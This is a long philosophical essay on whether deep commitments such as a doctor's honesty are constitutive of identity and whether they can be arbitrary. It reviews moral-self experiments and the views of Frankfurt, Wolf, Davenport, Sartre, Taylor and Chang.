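Philosophers who write about these commitments often appeal to what most people would say about a case, and psychologists have now put such cases to many people. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) report an experiment similar to the example of the doctor's two pills. They had 209 Americans imagine pills that each permanently altered one part of a person's mind and nothing else. For each of 62 traits, participants rated how much someone would change if a pill removed it, from 0% ("They're the same person as before") to 100% ("They're completely different now"). The average rating was 35.5% for removing the wish to be a doctor and 64.3% for removing empathy for the suffering of others.

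The groups of traits differed in the same way. Moral traits averaged 60.7, personality traits such as shyness 51.8, and desires and preferences 40.4. Memories scored 39.2, about the same as desires, although Locke based personal identity on memory.

In a separate experiment, 118 people imagined that someone had been reincarnated with their "true self" intact, though some superficial traits might have changed. Participants then saw pairs of traits, one moral and one not, and chose the trait more likely to have survived. They chose honesty in 89% of its pairings and ambition in 33%.

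The experiments compare moral traits with non-moral ones, so although the results seem to support the doctor, they don't directly test her distinction between a commitment and a desire. Strohminger and Nichols deliberately kept moral desires out of the "desires and preferences" group. Their moral group also included kleptomania, cowardice and being a jerk, which hardly anyone is committed to. The items closest to the violinist who would refuse a pill that ended their love of music are enjoying rock music (29.3) and knowing how to play the piano (29.5), but neither describes someone who has organised a life around playing.

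Two other items are relevant to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants his desire to abstain to win. Craving cigarettes scored 38.9 and the desire to quit smoking scored 36.4. These scores don't support Frankfurt's view of which desire is the man's own. People who shared that view might expect him to change more by losing the wish to stop than by losing the craving. But two items in a long list are a poor test, since nobody told participants how the smoker felt about either desire.

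Strohminger and Nichols also asked 148 people about an accountant called Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five versions and rated the statement that the recipient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 when Jim was mentally unchanged, 3.7 both when he had lost all his desires and when he had lost all his memories, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. On average, participants slightly agreed that he was still Jim after losing his desires but slightly disagreed after he lost his conscience.

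The version without desires is hard to imagine, though. In it, Jim wants nothing but otherwise "thinks and acts the same way as before". If wanting something is part of valuing it, as Watson thinks, Jim has lost his values too. But participants may have pictured a listless man who still had his principles.

### Shared beliefs, disputed beliefs and caring

Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, came closer to the doctor's question by asking about moral beliefs instead of traits. In their first study, 103 American adults imagined a pill that changed one thing about themselves and, separately, one that changed one thing about a stranger called Chris. On average, they judged that they would change by 41.5% if the pill altered a widely shared moral belief, such as whether murder is wrong. The average was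 35.1% for controversial moral beliefs, such as whether abortion is wrong, 35.5% for memories and 27.9% for preferences, such as a favourite colour. The figures for Chris were similar.

People seem to separate moral beliefs from preferences, but less sharply than the doctor's language suggests. Every average was below 50%, so participants on average judged that even changing one's mind about murder would leave a person closer to "the same person" than to "completely different". The gap between controversial moral beliefs and preferences was not statistically reliable when participants rated themselves, but it was reliable in a second study of 266 people, where the averages were 40.7% for the beliefs and 33.1% for the preferences.

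The doctor's refusal to tell comforting lies probably belongs among the controversial beliefs. Science Trends' *Do moral beliefs shape personalities in adults and adolescents* summarises later work with children and adults, and its example of a controversial belief is whether small lies are acceptable when they cheer someone up. Both age groups thought that changing a widely shared belief would alter a person more than changing a controversial one. If the earlier averages are a guide, people would place the doctor's refusal about halfway between a belief about murder and a favourite colour.

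Participants gave the most weight to beliefs that nearly everyone shares. Frankfurt's theory would lead us to expect the reverse, because he thought that such widely shared concerns can't make someone the particular person they are.

Heiphetz and colleagues think people's relationships explain the difference. Someone who decides that stealing is fine will find it hard to keep friends, but someone who changes their mind about abortion can usually find new ones. In a third study, 115 people rated how important each belief was to them and how much changing it would affect their relationships with others in their community. They then rated how much they themselves would change. In that last rating, the gap between shared and controversial beliefs was about 17 points. It shrank to about 8 when the researchers adjusted for the effect on relationships, and to about 10 when they adjusted for importance.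 The researchers conclude that relationships explain the gap better, but the two adjusted figures are close, and both come from correlations among answers that the same people gave in one sitting.

If they are right, "I wouldn't be myself" may partly mean "the people around me wouldn't know how to treat me". That would be a real loss for the doctor, whose patients rely on her. But the frightened colleague could say the same, because his patients would also stop trusting him if they caught him lying.

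The second study comes closest to testing whether caring matters. The researchers told some participants that the pill had changed only things Chris cared about very deeply, and others that it had changed only things Chris did not care about very deeply. The average change was 49.8% in the first group and 39.7% in the second. They found no reliable evidence that this difference depended on whether the pill changed a moral belief, a memory or a preference. So when someone cares deeply about a preference, people take its loss more seriously, much as Frankfurt would. The instructions must have been confusing at times, since the second group had to imagine a Chris who did not care very deeply about the wrongness of murder.

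Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) propose another explanation in *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity*. They suggest that a change disrupts identity more when it affects a causally central feature, one that a person believes many of their other features result from or are connected to. Suppose the violinist's love of music explains their friendships, their patience and the city they live in, while their politeness explains very little. Then losing the love of music should seem to change them more, even though politeness is the more moral trait. An earlier conference paper, *Is the Self-Concept like other Concepts*, describes three experiments that measured or manipulated causal centrality. Participants judged changes to more central features as more disruptive, both to their own identity and to other people's.

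This proposal fits Velleman's account of the students who based many of their beliefs about themselves on being Christian. It also suggests why moral traits usually score so highly, since people may assume that much else about a person depends on their conscience. But if causal centrality fully explains constitutive commitments, they are not a special kind of attitude, and an ordinary desire could become one if enough of a person's life came to depend on it.

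### Living with someone who has changed

Many people have watched an illness change someone they love. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people, mostly husbands and wives of patients, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy, honesty and self-restraint. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement.

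The researchers asked respondents whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, on a scale from 1 ("no, not at all") to 4 ("yes, all the time"). The average rating was 2.30 for frontotemporal dementia, 2.02 for Alzheimer's and 1.41 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Severity doesn't explain the order, because respondents described the three illnesses as about equally disabling in daily life.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of symptom was associated with perceived loss of identity when the others were held constant. They measured perceived identity by combining the question about strangers with three others, such as whether the patient was still the same person underneath. The coefficient for moral change was 0.73, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how far patients typically varied) in moral change predicted a difference of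 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity. The coefficient for loss of language was 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral traits such as humour and curiosity had no measurable effect.

The finding about memory is less certain for the Alzheimer's patients alone. Among them, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, compared with a little over 0.5 for moral change. The researchers treat the 0.28 as no effect because it wasn't statistically significant, but a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 114.

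The raters' own feelings may also have biased their answers. A woman who feels she has lost her husband may remember him as kinder than he was, and then report a larger moral change. The researchers found that perceived identity change accounted for the link between moral change and a worsening relationship, and that the reverse model fitted less well. But they surveyed each family only once, so they couldn't see which change came first.

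For the doctor's case, the study's main limitation is that families didn't rate lost desires as a separate category. The model for frontotemporal dementia included apathy among the moral symptoms. The study is therefore good evidence that moral change can make someone seem like a stranger, but little evidence about whether losing a cherished ambition would do the same. And a woman who says her husband seems like a stranger usually still drives him to his appointments. Like Clytemnestra, she treats her husband as the man she married.

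### When observers approve

Several arguments about valuing depend on our reactions to stories. Many readers feel sure that Huckleberry Finn values helping Jim, whatever he believes about property. They might feel less sure if they disapproved of what he did.

Joshua Knobe and Erica Preston-Roedder tested something like this in *The Ordinary Concept of Valuing* (2009). Participants read about a man whose feelings conflicted with what he believed he ought to do. In one version, he believed in advancing his own race at the expense of others but felt drawn towards racial equality. The other version reversed the belief and the feeling. Participants were more willing to say that he really valued what he felt drawn to when it was equality.

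In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe found a similar pattern in judgements about which part of someone is their true self. Participants tended to think that people who changed for the better were revealing their true selves, but were less inclined to think so when people changed for the worse. Participants judged what was better by their own morals, so liberals and conservatives could disagree about the same person's true self.

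Researchers call this the belief in a good true self, and it casts doubt on using such judgements as evidence. Suppose two observers agree about what a man desires, what he endorses and what he would do under pressure, but one says that his faith is who he really is and the other says that his attraction to men is. If each is following their own moral views, their disagreement is evidence only about the observers. The commenter who compared the heroin addict with the gay man thought the difference lay in what each man wanted to want. Another possibility is that most readers of the thread approved of one man's desire and not the other's.

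The same doubt applies to the sadist who says he wouldn't be himself without his cruelty. Most of us would want to tell him that he is mistaken and that his cruelty came from a bad childhood. We would rarely say that about the doctor's honesty, though it probably came from her childhood too.

Someone could deny that this is a bias. Perhaps approval is part of what "values" means, as wrongness is part of what "murder" means, and participants were using the word correctly. But even then, the philosopher couldn't use our willingness to call something a person's value as a neutral guide to that person's attitudes, because we would partly be praising it.

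The belief doesn't seem to be limited to Americans. According to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, researchers have also found it among Russians, and among Tibetan Buddhists, who explicitly deny that there is a self. But it may have limits. *Reply to decision letter #372* describes a replication of the work by Newman and his colleagues that also asked how far each change reflected a person's "surface self". Average ratings for good and bad changes were almost identical, at 47.4 and 47.6, while morally neutral changes scored 54.3. On that question, people treated moral changes as less superficial than neutral ones, whether the changes were good or bad.

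The belief that everyone is good underneath also can't explain all the results about morality and identity. It does fit what Strohminger and Nichols found when they asked 79 people about meeting an old friend again after 40 years. A friend who had become racist seemed more changed (74.1%) than one who had become honest (61.0%). But in the study with the pills, people thought losing psychopathy would change a person more than losing any other trait (73.6%). If they simply held this belief, a cure for psychopathy should have seemed more like a return to who the person really was. The wording may account for some of this, since only the questions about the old friend mentioned a "true self".

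Observers' own characters also seem to matter. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of one research group's work, reports that people with more psychopathic traits, though well short of a clinical diagnosis, give moral changes less weight or no extra weight. They may be missing something that other people see, or perhaps we all treat whatever we happen to want from other people as essential to who they are.

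The doctor is talking about herself, and Molouki and Bartels (2017) point out that earlier findings about how people see changes in themselves conflict. People expect to improve over their lives and describe improvement as self-discovery, but some studies find that imagining any change to their core traits makes them feel less connected to their future selves. The second pill would make the doctor worse by her present standards, so believing that her true self is good would be enough to make her say that someone else would wake up the next morning.

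### Offers of money

Participants give up nothing when they move a slider. Other researchers have studied what people refuse to trade, and call a value sacred, religious or not, if someone won't exchange it for money or other material goods.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and their colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required giving up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some versions added a material benefit, which increased anger and support for violence among people who treated the issue as sacred. Their opposition softened when the other side also gave up something sacred to it.

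A simple calculation of desirability wouldn't predict this, because if o is the deal and b is a benefit that people want, V(o and b) should be greater than V(o). Offering the doctor money to take the second pill might likewise make her more determined to refuse it. But if she were offered the cure for her patients' disease, she could consider it without feeling insulted, because the cure serves something else she holds sacred.

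A decision theorist can still keep the formula, however, because being bribed is part of the outcome, and people may dislike it more than they like the money. The same happens with ordinary wants. If a friend offered to pay for a dinner you had cooked, you would probably enjoy the evening less, but nobody would infer that hospitality makes you who you are. When an offer backfires, it shows that people are unwilling to trade something for money, which is true of many things besides constitutive commitments.

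Gregory Berns and his colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains as they read statements about themselves, ranging from trivial ones, such as preferring a certain soft drink, to grave ones, such as being willing to kill an innocent person. Afterwards, participants could earn up to $100 by signing a statement that contradicted one of their answers. People showed more activity in regions the researchers associate with retrieving rules and judging right and wrong when they read statements they later refused to disown at any price. The researchers didn't find the pattern they would expect if people had been weighing costs and benefits.

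This is some evidence that people process such values as rules, though not strong evidence, because a brain region usually has several functions and activity in it doesn't show which one was in use. Refusing $100 is also a weak test. The doctor might refuse to sign even the statement about soft drinks for that amount, because signing it would be a lie.

### Giving people the distinction

All these experiments let participants decide what "the same person" or "values" means. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead gave participants definitions very close to the two senses of "values" in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They defined a shallow preference as something you want, such as blue Skittles rather than red ones, and said that losing it wouldn't ordinarily change your identity. They defined a deep value as something you want to want on reflection, such as being just. They added that deep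 values often become part of a person's identity and that differences over them cause moral disagreement.

Twenty-eight people then rated 20 pairs each, on a scale from −2 (a difference in deep values) to +2 (a difference in shallow preferences). The deep pairs set one moral duty against another, or one of Schwartz's values against another. The shallow pairs included formal versus informal forms of address. The deep pairs averaged −0.98 and the shallow pairs 0.34, a difference of about one standard deviation. People classified 70% of the pairs as the researchers had, not counting ratings at the midpoint. This rose to 91% when the researchers kept only the 20 shallow pairs they wanted to use.

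The second figure exaggerates the distinction, because the researchers chose those 20 pairs partly based on the same ratings. The first is also hard to interpret, because the definitions mentioned identity and gave justice and honesty as examples of deep values, and justice was then among the items. So people can apply the distinction, at least to clear cases, when someone explains it to them, but the ratings don't show whether they would have drawn it unprompted. The shallow pairs also averaged only a little above the midpoint, which suggests that many people weren't sure how shallow those pairs were.

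The definition of a deep value also combines several features that don't always occur together. Frankfurt's physician wants to want the drug, but that wish isn't part of his identity. The alcoholic's desire to drink is central to who she is, but she would gladly be rid of it. The violinist's love of music may be part of their identity without causing any moral disagreement. The researchers would have needed to include cases like these to find out which features people were responding to.

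One study used this distinction to test nine language models from 2024 and 2025. The models were given examples of a user repeatedly choosing options that combined one value with one superficial feature, such as formal language. When later options separated the two, the models predicted in only 30% of cases that the user would follow the value, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Answers in degrees

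Strohminger and Nichols present their 2014 experiments as research on people's beliefs about numerical identity. But their participants said that someone who had lost their empathy would be 64% changed, and numerical identity is all or nothing. The researchers know this, and cite earlier findings that ordinary people think a person can partly survive. Participants may instead have taken the question to be how different the person would seem, not whether the person would survive.

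Asking people about Jim's mortgage and marriage might distinguish these readings. If they thought the man without a conscience was literally someone else, they should say that he owes the bank nothing and that Jim's wife could remarry without a divorce. If they said he must keep up the payments, they would mean "no longer Jim" as a remark about his character.

The answers could also depend on where researchers ask. *Being oneself through time*, a study of 55 cultures, starts from the idea that people have to construct a sense of being the same person over time, and that cultures may differ in what they base it on. Suppose people in one country thought that the doctor's honesty made her who she was, and people in another thought that her family did. We would learn something about how each country classifies values, but the doctor could move from one to the other without any change in what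 she could bring herself to say to a patient.

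## If someone cannot give up a value, can it still be arbitrary?

Suppose the doctor is right that she can't bring herself to give up honesty. A colleague might still say that she just happens to be made that way. Some people can't bring themselves to forgive an insult, and others can't support any football team but their father's, but we don't usually conclude that the grudge or the team deserves such loyalty. Frankfurt still thinks that what people can't help caring about is the firmest basis they can have for deciding how to live.

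### Five meanings of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls a value arbitrary may mean any of five things:

- The person could adopt it or drop it at will, just by deciding to.
- No reason supports it.
- It depends on a history that could have gone otherwise.
- Its content has no limits, so the person could have valued anything else in the same way.
- The person couldn't defend it to someone who lacks it.

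A value can be arbitrary in one of these ways without being arbitrary in the others, and so can a belief. The doctor believes that washing her hands prevents infection. She wouldn't believe this if she had lived in the fourteenth century, but she has excellent evidence for it and could defend it to anyone willing to examine that evidence.

The table applies the five meanings to her desire for the prize and her commitment to honesty. It assumes she loves honesty as wholeheartedly as Frankfurt's account requires.

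| Meaning of "arbitrary" | Her desire for the prize | Her commitment to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| She could adopt or drop it at will | No, but she can take a pill to be rid of it | No, and she can't bring herself to take the pill |
| No reason supports it | Partly: good research deserves prizes, but not necessarily hers | Disputed |
| It depends on a history that could have gone otherwise | Yes | Yes |
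| Its content has no limits | Largely: people can want almost anything | Largely: people can love almost anything |
| She couldn't defend it to someone who lacks it | Partly: others may understand it without sharing it | Partly: it depends on what else they care about |

The first row is weaker evidence than one might expect that constitutive commitments aren't arbitrary. Chang (2013) points out in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that nobody can come to want something merely by deciding to want it. The doctor needed a pill to stop wanting her prize. If being unable to switch off a value were enough to make it non-arbitrary, a craving for crisps would be no more arbitrary than her honesty. Honesty differs from the prize in this row only because she can't set out to lose it.

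### Hume's scratched finger

David Hume claimed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched doesn't offend against reason. If he was right, reason sets no limit on what people can value. Frankfurt replies in "Getting It Right", the second of his two lectures from 2004. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The man in Hume's example makes no logical mistake. He need not contradict himself or draw a bad inference, so he is formally rational.
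2. We would still say that he was crazy, and we would mean it literally. Since his reasoning may be perfect, the fault must lie in his will. Frankfurt calls this volitional irrationality.
3. The man isn't volitionally irrational just because his preferences are unusual. He is prepared to make a choice that the rest of us couldn't bring ourselves to make under any circumstances.
4. So the will has limits, as formal reason does. We can't even conceive of an exception to a law of logic. We can conceive of a man who breaks a limit of the will, but doing what he does is unthinkable for us.
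5. These limits come from us. Nothing is important in itself, so the limits can't be our response to an importance that was there already.
6. We can't change the limits by choosing to. They are therefore objective in the sense of being outside our voluntary control, even though they exist only in our minds.
7. Nearly everyone shares some of these limits, and others belong to particular people. What a person can't help wholeheartedly loving settles what that person should care about, and there is no higher authority to appeal to.

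The second step seems right about Hume's man, and Frankfurt illustrates this well with someone who calmly considers whether to destroy the world to save his finger from a scratch, and decides against it. A decision theorist could give the scratch a value of −1 and the end of the world −1,000,000,000,000, and the sum would support his decision. But we would still think something was badly wrong with a man who needed to do the sum.

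The third step is less secure, because it treats what the rest of us can't do as the standard. Trollope's Lord Fawn couldn't bring himself to discuss his fiancée with a man of low class. If everyone he knew shared this inability, they would find a man without it very strange, but that man wouldn't be irrational. Frankfurt says the limits he has in mind belong to human nature from the start and don't come from culture or habit. They include our aversion to chronic suffering and endless boredom, and our attachment to life, health and company. His claim is plausible for these examples, but he offers no general test for telling human nature from the habits of a social class.

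A person could lack even these shared limits without having missed any truth. Frankfurt allows that someone could love death or disability for its own sake without contradicting himself. Such a man wouldn't have overlooked evidence or miscalculated. His will would be "deformed" rather than mistaken, and nobody could argue him out of what he loved. Many philosophers think an act is right only if one could justify it to other rational beings. Frankfurt replies that those beings would have to be volitionally rational too, since an argument that justified the act to us might give someone who loved misery a reason to condemn it.

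The shared limits also exclude very little. Frankfurt's reply applies to Hume's man, but the sadist who enjoys torturing animals may want to stay alive, keep his health and see his friends as much as anyone does. Frankfurt tries to connect morality with the limits by suggesting that moral principles describe how people with these concerns would reasonably arrange their relations with one another. But earlier in the same lecture he says that a person who knew exactly what morality required would still have to decide how much to care about it. So the sadist could accept Frankfurt's whole account of where morality comes from and still care very little about being moral.

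Frankfurt sets almost no limits on the content of personal loves. He also admits that reason can't resolve every conflict between people's final ends. What other people love may require them to harm or destroy what we love, even if neither side has made a mistake. In that case there may be nothing to do except "to separate or to slug it out". He finds this discouraging but says it is a fact of life, not a fault in his theory.

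In a footnote, Frankfurt compares his argument with one of Descartes's. Descartes couldn't help accepting ideas that he perceived clearly and distinctly, but he didn't think he could rely on them until he had argued that God wouldn't have made him so defective that they misled him. Frankfurt wants people to have a similar confidence in the necessities of their wills, but he offers no counterpart to God. He could reply that he doesn't need one, because a belief we can't help having may be false, but if nothing is important in itself, there are no independent facts that our loves could fail to fit. His argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth step.

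### Is anything worth loving?

Frankfurt denies that loving one thing is as good as loving another. Someone may care about both worldly success and peace of mind, find that one gets in the way of the other, and then learn which they love more. They may also have been wrong about what they love or what it is like. But all these corrections rely on facts about the object, the person, and what else the person cares about. Frankfurt says that once the person knows these facts, there is nothing further for them to be right or wrong about.

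The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks that some of the worry about arbitrariness remains. In "The True, the Good, and the Lovable: Frankfurt's Avoidance of Objectivity" (2002), she objects that what we love should be worth loving. *Harry Frankfurt, love and the good life* draws on Frankfurt to criticise the view that a good life consists in getting what one desires. It also takes up Wolf's point that the objective value of what we care about has to count.

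Wolf agrees with Frankfurt about a good deal. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2009), she mentions visiting her brother in hospital and staying up all night to sew her daughter a Halloween costume. She does these things out of love, not for her own benefit or because morality demands them. But she adds that if we want to keep talking about meaning in people's lives, we have to allow a kind of objectivity into our discussion of values.

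Suppose a man has spent thirty years counting the cars that pass his window. He is cheerful and sociable, would feel he had lapsed if he missed a day, and couldn't bring himself to stop. By Frankfurt's standards, he has little left to learn about what he should care about. Wolf could say that he has devoted his life to something that doesn't deserve it, and that his inability to stop makes this worse. Her view has some appeal, even if part of what bothers us is that we would be bored in his place.

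Frankfurt has several replies. The most ambitious is that the idea of being important in itself leads to a regress. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since a trivial one isn't enough. To know whether counting cars is important, we would need to know whether the difference it makes is important. That difference would have to make a further important difference, and so on without end. Frankfurt thinks the regress stops only at something a person actually cares about, and what a person cares about is a plain fact.

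The regress shows that not everything can get its importance from something else, but it doesn't show that only caring can end the regress. Wolf could say that the end of a child's pain is an important difference, and that nobody needs to point to a further difference to explain why. Frankfurt would ask, fairly, how we are supposed to detect such importance, since people who believe in it usually leave this obscure. But Wolf can ask in return why a man's caring about counting cars should make it important, even to him, that he goes on counting them.

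Frankfurt also relies on his point that parents don't love their children for their merits. This is convincing about children, though Wolf could accept it, because a child can be worth loving without being better than other children. It is less convincing about ideals, because people ask whether an ideal deserves their devotion before they commit to it, and sometimes give it up when they decide it doesn't.

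He also argues that people can reasonably ignore things they know to be valuable, as the music lover ignores death metal, so knowing what has value doesn't tell them what to care about. That is true, but Wolf only needs to claim that a thing's worth is one consideration among others. A person could have to choose among worthwhile things for personal reasons and still make a mistake by choosing something worthless.

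### The wholehearted villain

Counting cars harms nobody, but suppose the sadist loves cruelty in Frankfurt's sense. He cares about it for its own sake, feels no conflict about it, and couldn't bring himself to take a pill that would make him kind.

Frankfurt would first ask whether the sadist has understood himself. If his friends began to leave him, the sadist might find that he loved them more than his cruelty. If he didn't, Frankfurt accepts that we may have no rational way to change his mind. But he doesn't think we have to treat the cruelty as a harmless difference of taste. In his view, moral blame is a way of being angry with someone who deliberately injures something we love, which here includes the sadist's victims and our own moral ideals.

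He adds that philosophers who hope to prove immorality irrational have misunderstood what is wrong with it. We don't respond to sinners as we do to fools. If the sadist had merely failed to follow a proof, we would learn about his cleverness but very little about his character, and in a sense he would be excused.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the sadist must have made an error in reasoning. It doesn't answer Wolf, who can say that the sadist's reasoning is fine and that cruelty is still not worth loving. The account of anger also applies to the sadist's own anger. If a vet rescues the animals, she deliberately injures something he loves, and his anger at her has the same structure as our anger at him. Frankfurt can tell us to side with the vet, given what we care about, but he can't say that the sadist's ideal is less worthy than hers from a standpoint independent of what anyone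 cares about.

The ideal of wholeheartedness has a related problem. In *Wholehearted Love*, Jech (2009) says that Frankfurt wants to show that everyone has reason to be wholehearted about whatever they love. Jech argues that this would be so only if reason, or something else with authority over us, gave us grounds for loving some things and not others. If a sadist sometimes feels sick at what he is doing, few of us would want to cure him of his doubts. Frankfurt follows Spinoza in praising contentment with one's own motives as the highest good we can hope for, and he notes that Spinoza doesn't claim it is enough to make a life good. But what he says might be missing is relief from suffering, disappointment and failure, and a contented sadist may have all of that.

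### Coming to care for a reason

Frankfurt thinks that necessity, which a critic might hold against a value, is what saves our choices from being arbitrary. *Autonomy and the Self* (Kühler and Jelinek 2010) explains his reasoning. Imagine a person with no fixed limits on what she can choose to care about. She would need a criterion for choosing well, and if she could choose that too, she would need another criterion for that choice. Either this goes on forever or she stops somewhere for no reason, and the values she ends up with are provisional and can't really be her own. A person who can't help loving certain things avoids this regress because she can base her choices on those loves.

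John Davenport thinks this argument leaves out a possibility. In *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, he holds that people can recognise values and norms and form new cares guided by them. He calls this process "projective motivation". It takes longer than a decision and produces new motivation in response to considerations that seem to justify it. The new care need not serve any existing desire or commitment.

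The doctor's frightened colleague might change in this way. For years he has told the truth only to protect his licence. Then he watches a patient plan her last summer around an accurate prognosis and sees that she is owed the truth, whatever the medical board might do. Over the following months he comes to care about honesty. His love of honesty is new, but he didn't pick it at random. If this could be what happened to him, a person can lack unchosen limits and still not choose arbitrarily.

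Frankfurt could reply that the patient's summer moved the colleague because the colleague already cared a little about her, or about people in general. Frankfurt says that someone who tried to suspend all their convictions couldn't even begin to ask what it would be reasonable to care about. His reply would be hard to disprove in any particular case, since almost everyone has some earlier concern that could explain why they were moved. But Frankfurt's defenders would have to say this about every case, and it isn't obvious that the earlier concern is always the explanation. The colleague had presumably cared a little about his patients for years without caring about honesty at all.

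Davenport strengthens his position by granting that people may see what is valuable about a commitment only after they have begun to live by it. It doesn't follow that caring creates the value, since caring may just help them notice it, much as learning an instrument helps someone hear what a good player is doing.

Davenport also describes a case that is awkward for Frankfurt. Someone might care above all about staying spontaneous and never letting any ordinary human goal define him, and might find it unthinkable to give this project up. He would then have a kind of integrity, because he would be loyal to a volitional necessity that consisted entirely of avoiding cares. Davenport thinks the best answer is that the project isn't worthwhile, which Wolf could say but Frankfurt can't.

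Davenport's account depends on there being values for people to recognise. If the fifth step of Frankfurt's argument is correct, no such values exist, and the colleague only seemed to see one. So Davenport shows that Frankfurt's worry about empty choices establishes the need for necessity only when combined with the claim that nothing is important in itself.

### The mother and the Resistance

Jean-Paul Sartre held that people's values rest in the end on a choice made without reasons, which he called absurd because all reasons come into being through it. Frankfurt thinks a person cannot make such a choice their own. If Sartre was right, the doctor could adopt or drop even her deepest commitments at will.

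Sartre's best-known example is a young man in occupied France who has to decide whether to stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the Resistance. His mother may die in terrible sorrow if he goes, but the enemy is destroying the basis of decent relations between people. Sartre thinks that no principle can settle the matter and that the young man simply has to choose.

Charles Taylor uses Sartre's own example against him in "Responsibility for Self". Taylor says the young man has a dilemma only because he did not create the two claims on him. If a choice had given them their force, he could escape the dilemma at any moment by choosing to cancel one. He could also create an agonising dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream, and then end it by deciding not to have one.

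Taylor then removes the Resistance from the story. Suppose a man has an ailing mother and a chance to holiday on the Riviera. He can obviously choose to go, whatever he ought to do, but Taylor asks whether he could also choose that he ought to stay. If he just finds himself staying, he has hardly made a choice. If he suddenly feels that he owes it to his mother, he has come to see an obligation rather than chosen one. For a real choice, each option must have some pull on him. The pull of the Riviera is easy to understand, but the pull of staying can't be that he owes it to his mother, because the choice is supposed to create that debt. He can then only compare his preferences, like Taylor's simple weigher, and calling the result a duty doesn't make it more than a preference. If he chooses without regard to any pull, it is hard to understand what he did as a choice.

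Kühler and Jelinek find that Taylor's objection goes further than Frankfurt's. Frankfurt says that a choice without criteria couldn't be the person's own, whereas Taylor says that it couldn't be a choice at all. They also note that Sartre thought choice had limits. In his view, a person's body, history and psychological traits are given, and the person chooses whether to endorse or disown them.

A defender of Sartre could answer Taylor by saying that the young man's love for his mother is a given fact about him, which explains the pull, and that his choice would give it authority over him. That gives him something to choose between, but it is still hard to see why he should be in agony. On this view, neither pull has any authority until he chooses, so he could avoid much of the distress by disowning whichever was more troublesome.

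Taylor seems right that people don't experience their deepest values as chosen, and that they couldn't have chosen all of them. This doesn't make the values good. Guilt about divorce that comes from a strict upbringing also feels like a demand the person didn't choose, and Taylor counts such guilt as a compulsion. He recommends that people re-examine their deepest sense of what is important, but if that sense came from the same upbringing, they may only learn more about how they were raised.

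### Making a reason by committing

Taylor doesn't claim that the young man's dilemma has an answer. He says that a radical choice between the claims of his mother and his country is conceivable, but not that such a choice could create those claims. So even if the young man recognises everything they can rightly ask of him, he may still have to decide without a conclusive reason. We might think that at least this part of his life will be arbitrary.

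Chang thinks it need not be arbitrary. She begins with Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a theatre ticket. You don't normally have a reason to give a stranger $50, but if you are committed to Harry, you may have a reason to give him the money, or one of your kidneys if he needs it. She wants to explain how the commitment gives you these reasons.

The commitment she has in mind differs from a promise, a belief and a desire. A promise needs someone to receive it, but a person can commit to writing a book, or decide that Harry is "the one", without anybody else knowing. Two people in identical situations could both be reasonable if only one of them committed to Harry, but it would be odd for them to reach different beliefs about whether he is special from the same evidence. Commitments also sometimes go against everything a person wants to do. In one of her examples, a bachelor has no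 wish to look after a dead relative's child but commits to raising it as his own.

Chang proposes that in committing to Harry, you will that his interests be reasons for you, and that under the right conditions this makes them reasons. In an earlier paper, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) distinguishes reasons that are given to us from reasons that exist because of an act of will. She uses the distinction to explain why one rational person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach or scuba dive. Our wills can make this difference when the given reasons support neither option more than the other.

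On this view, the young man starts with good reasons to stay and good reasons to go. He can commit himself to his mother, and her needs then give him a further reason to stay. He may now have more reason to stay than to go, while someone in the same position who committed to the Resistance may have more reason to go. Neither man has made a mistake. They weren't rationally required to commit as they did, but each now has a reason for what he is doing.

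One objection is that if willing can create a reason, it seems that anyone could justify anything by willing hard enough. Chang says that someone who intends to cut off his thumb at noon doesn't gain a reason to do it, so she needs to explain why a commitment can create a reason when an intention can't. Part of the explanation is that commitments create reasons only when the given reasons leave the matter open, and the given reasons against cutting off a thumb settle it. But this explains only when we have the power, not what it consists in. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?* Chang grants that powers of this kind seem mysterious, and she argues that social practices, principles, interests or values won't fully explain them.

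The same restriction applies to the sadist. Chang says in a footnote that a person can commit to a project of serial murder, so she doesn't think commitment makes a project good. If the animals' suffering is a given reason against hurting them, as most people would say, it presumably settles the matter before the sadist's will can add anything. This is a better reply than Frankfurt's, but Chang can give it only because she believes in given reasons. Someone who agreed with Frankfurt that nothing is important in itself would need a different reply.

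Unlike Frankfurt, Chang thinks a commitment can be volitionally necessary but need not be. The bachelor could have refused to take the child, and he knew it. Yet Chang thinks commitments like his seem to reflect who a person already is, and he may be no more arbitrary in raising the child than a father who couldn't have done otherwise. If so, a value that someone decided to adopt can still escape one kind of arbitrariness, because there is a reason behind it.

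### What "I can't" leaves open

Necessity rules out one kind of arbitrariness for the doctor. She can't drop honesty at will or take the pill to get rid of it. But as the hospice example showed, she could take steps that end up weakening it. Davenport reads Frankfurt as allowing this if the loss is an unintended side effect.

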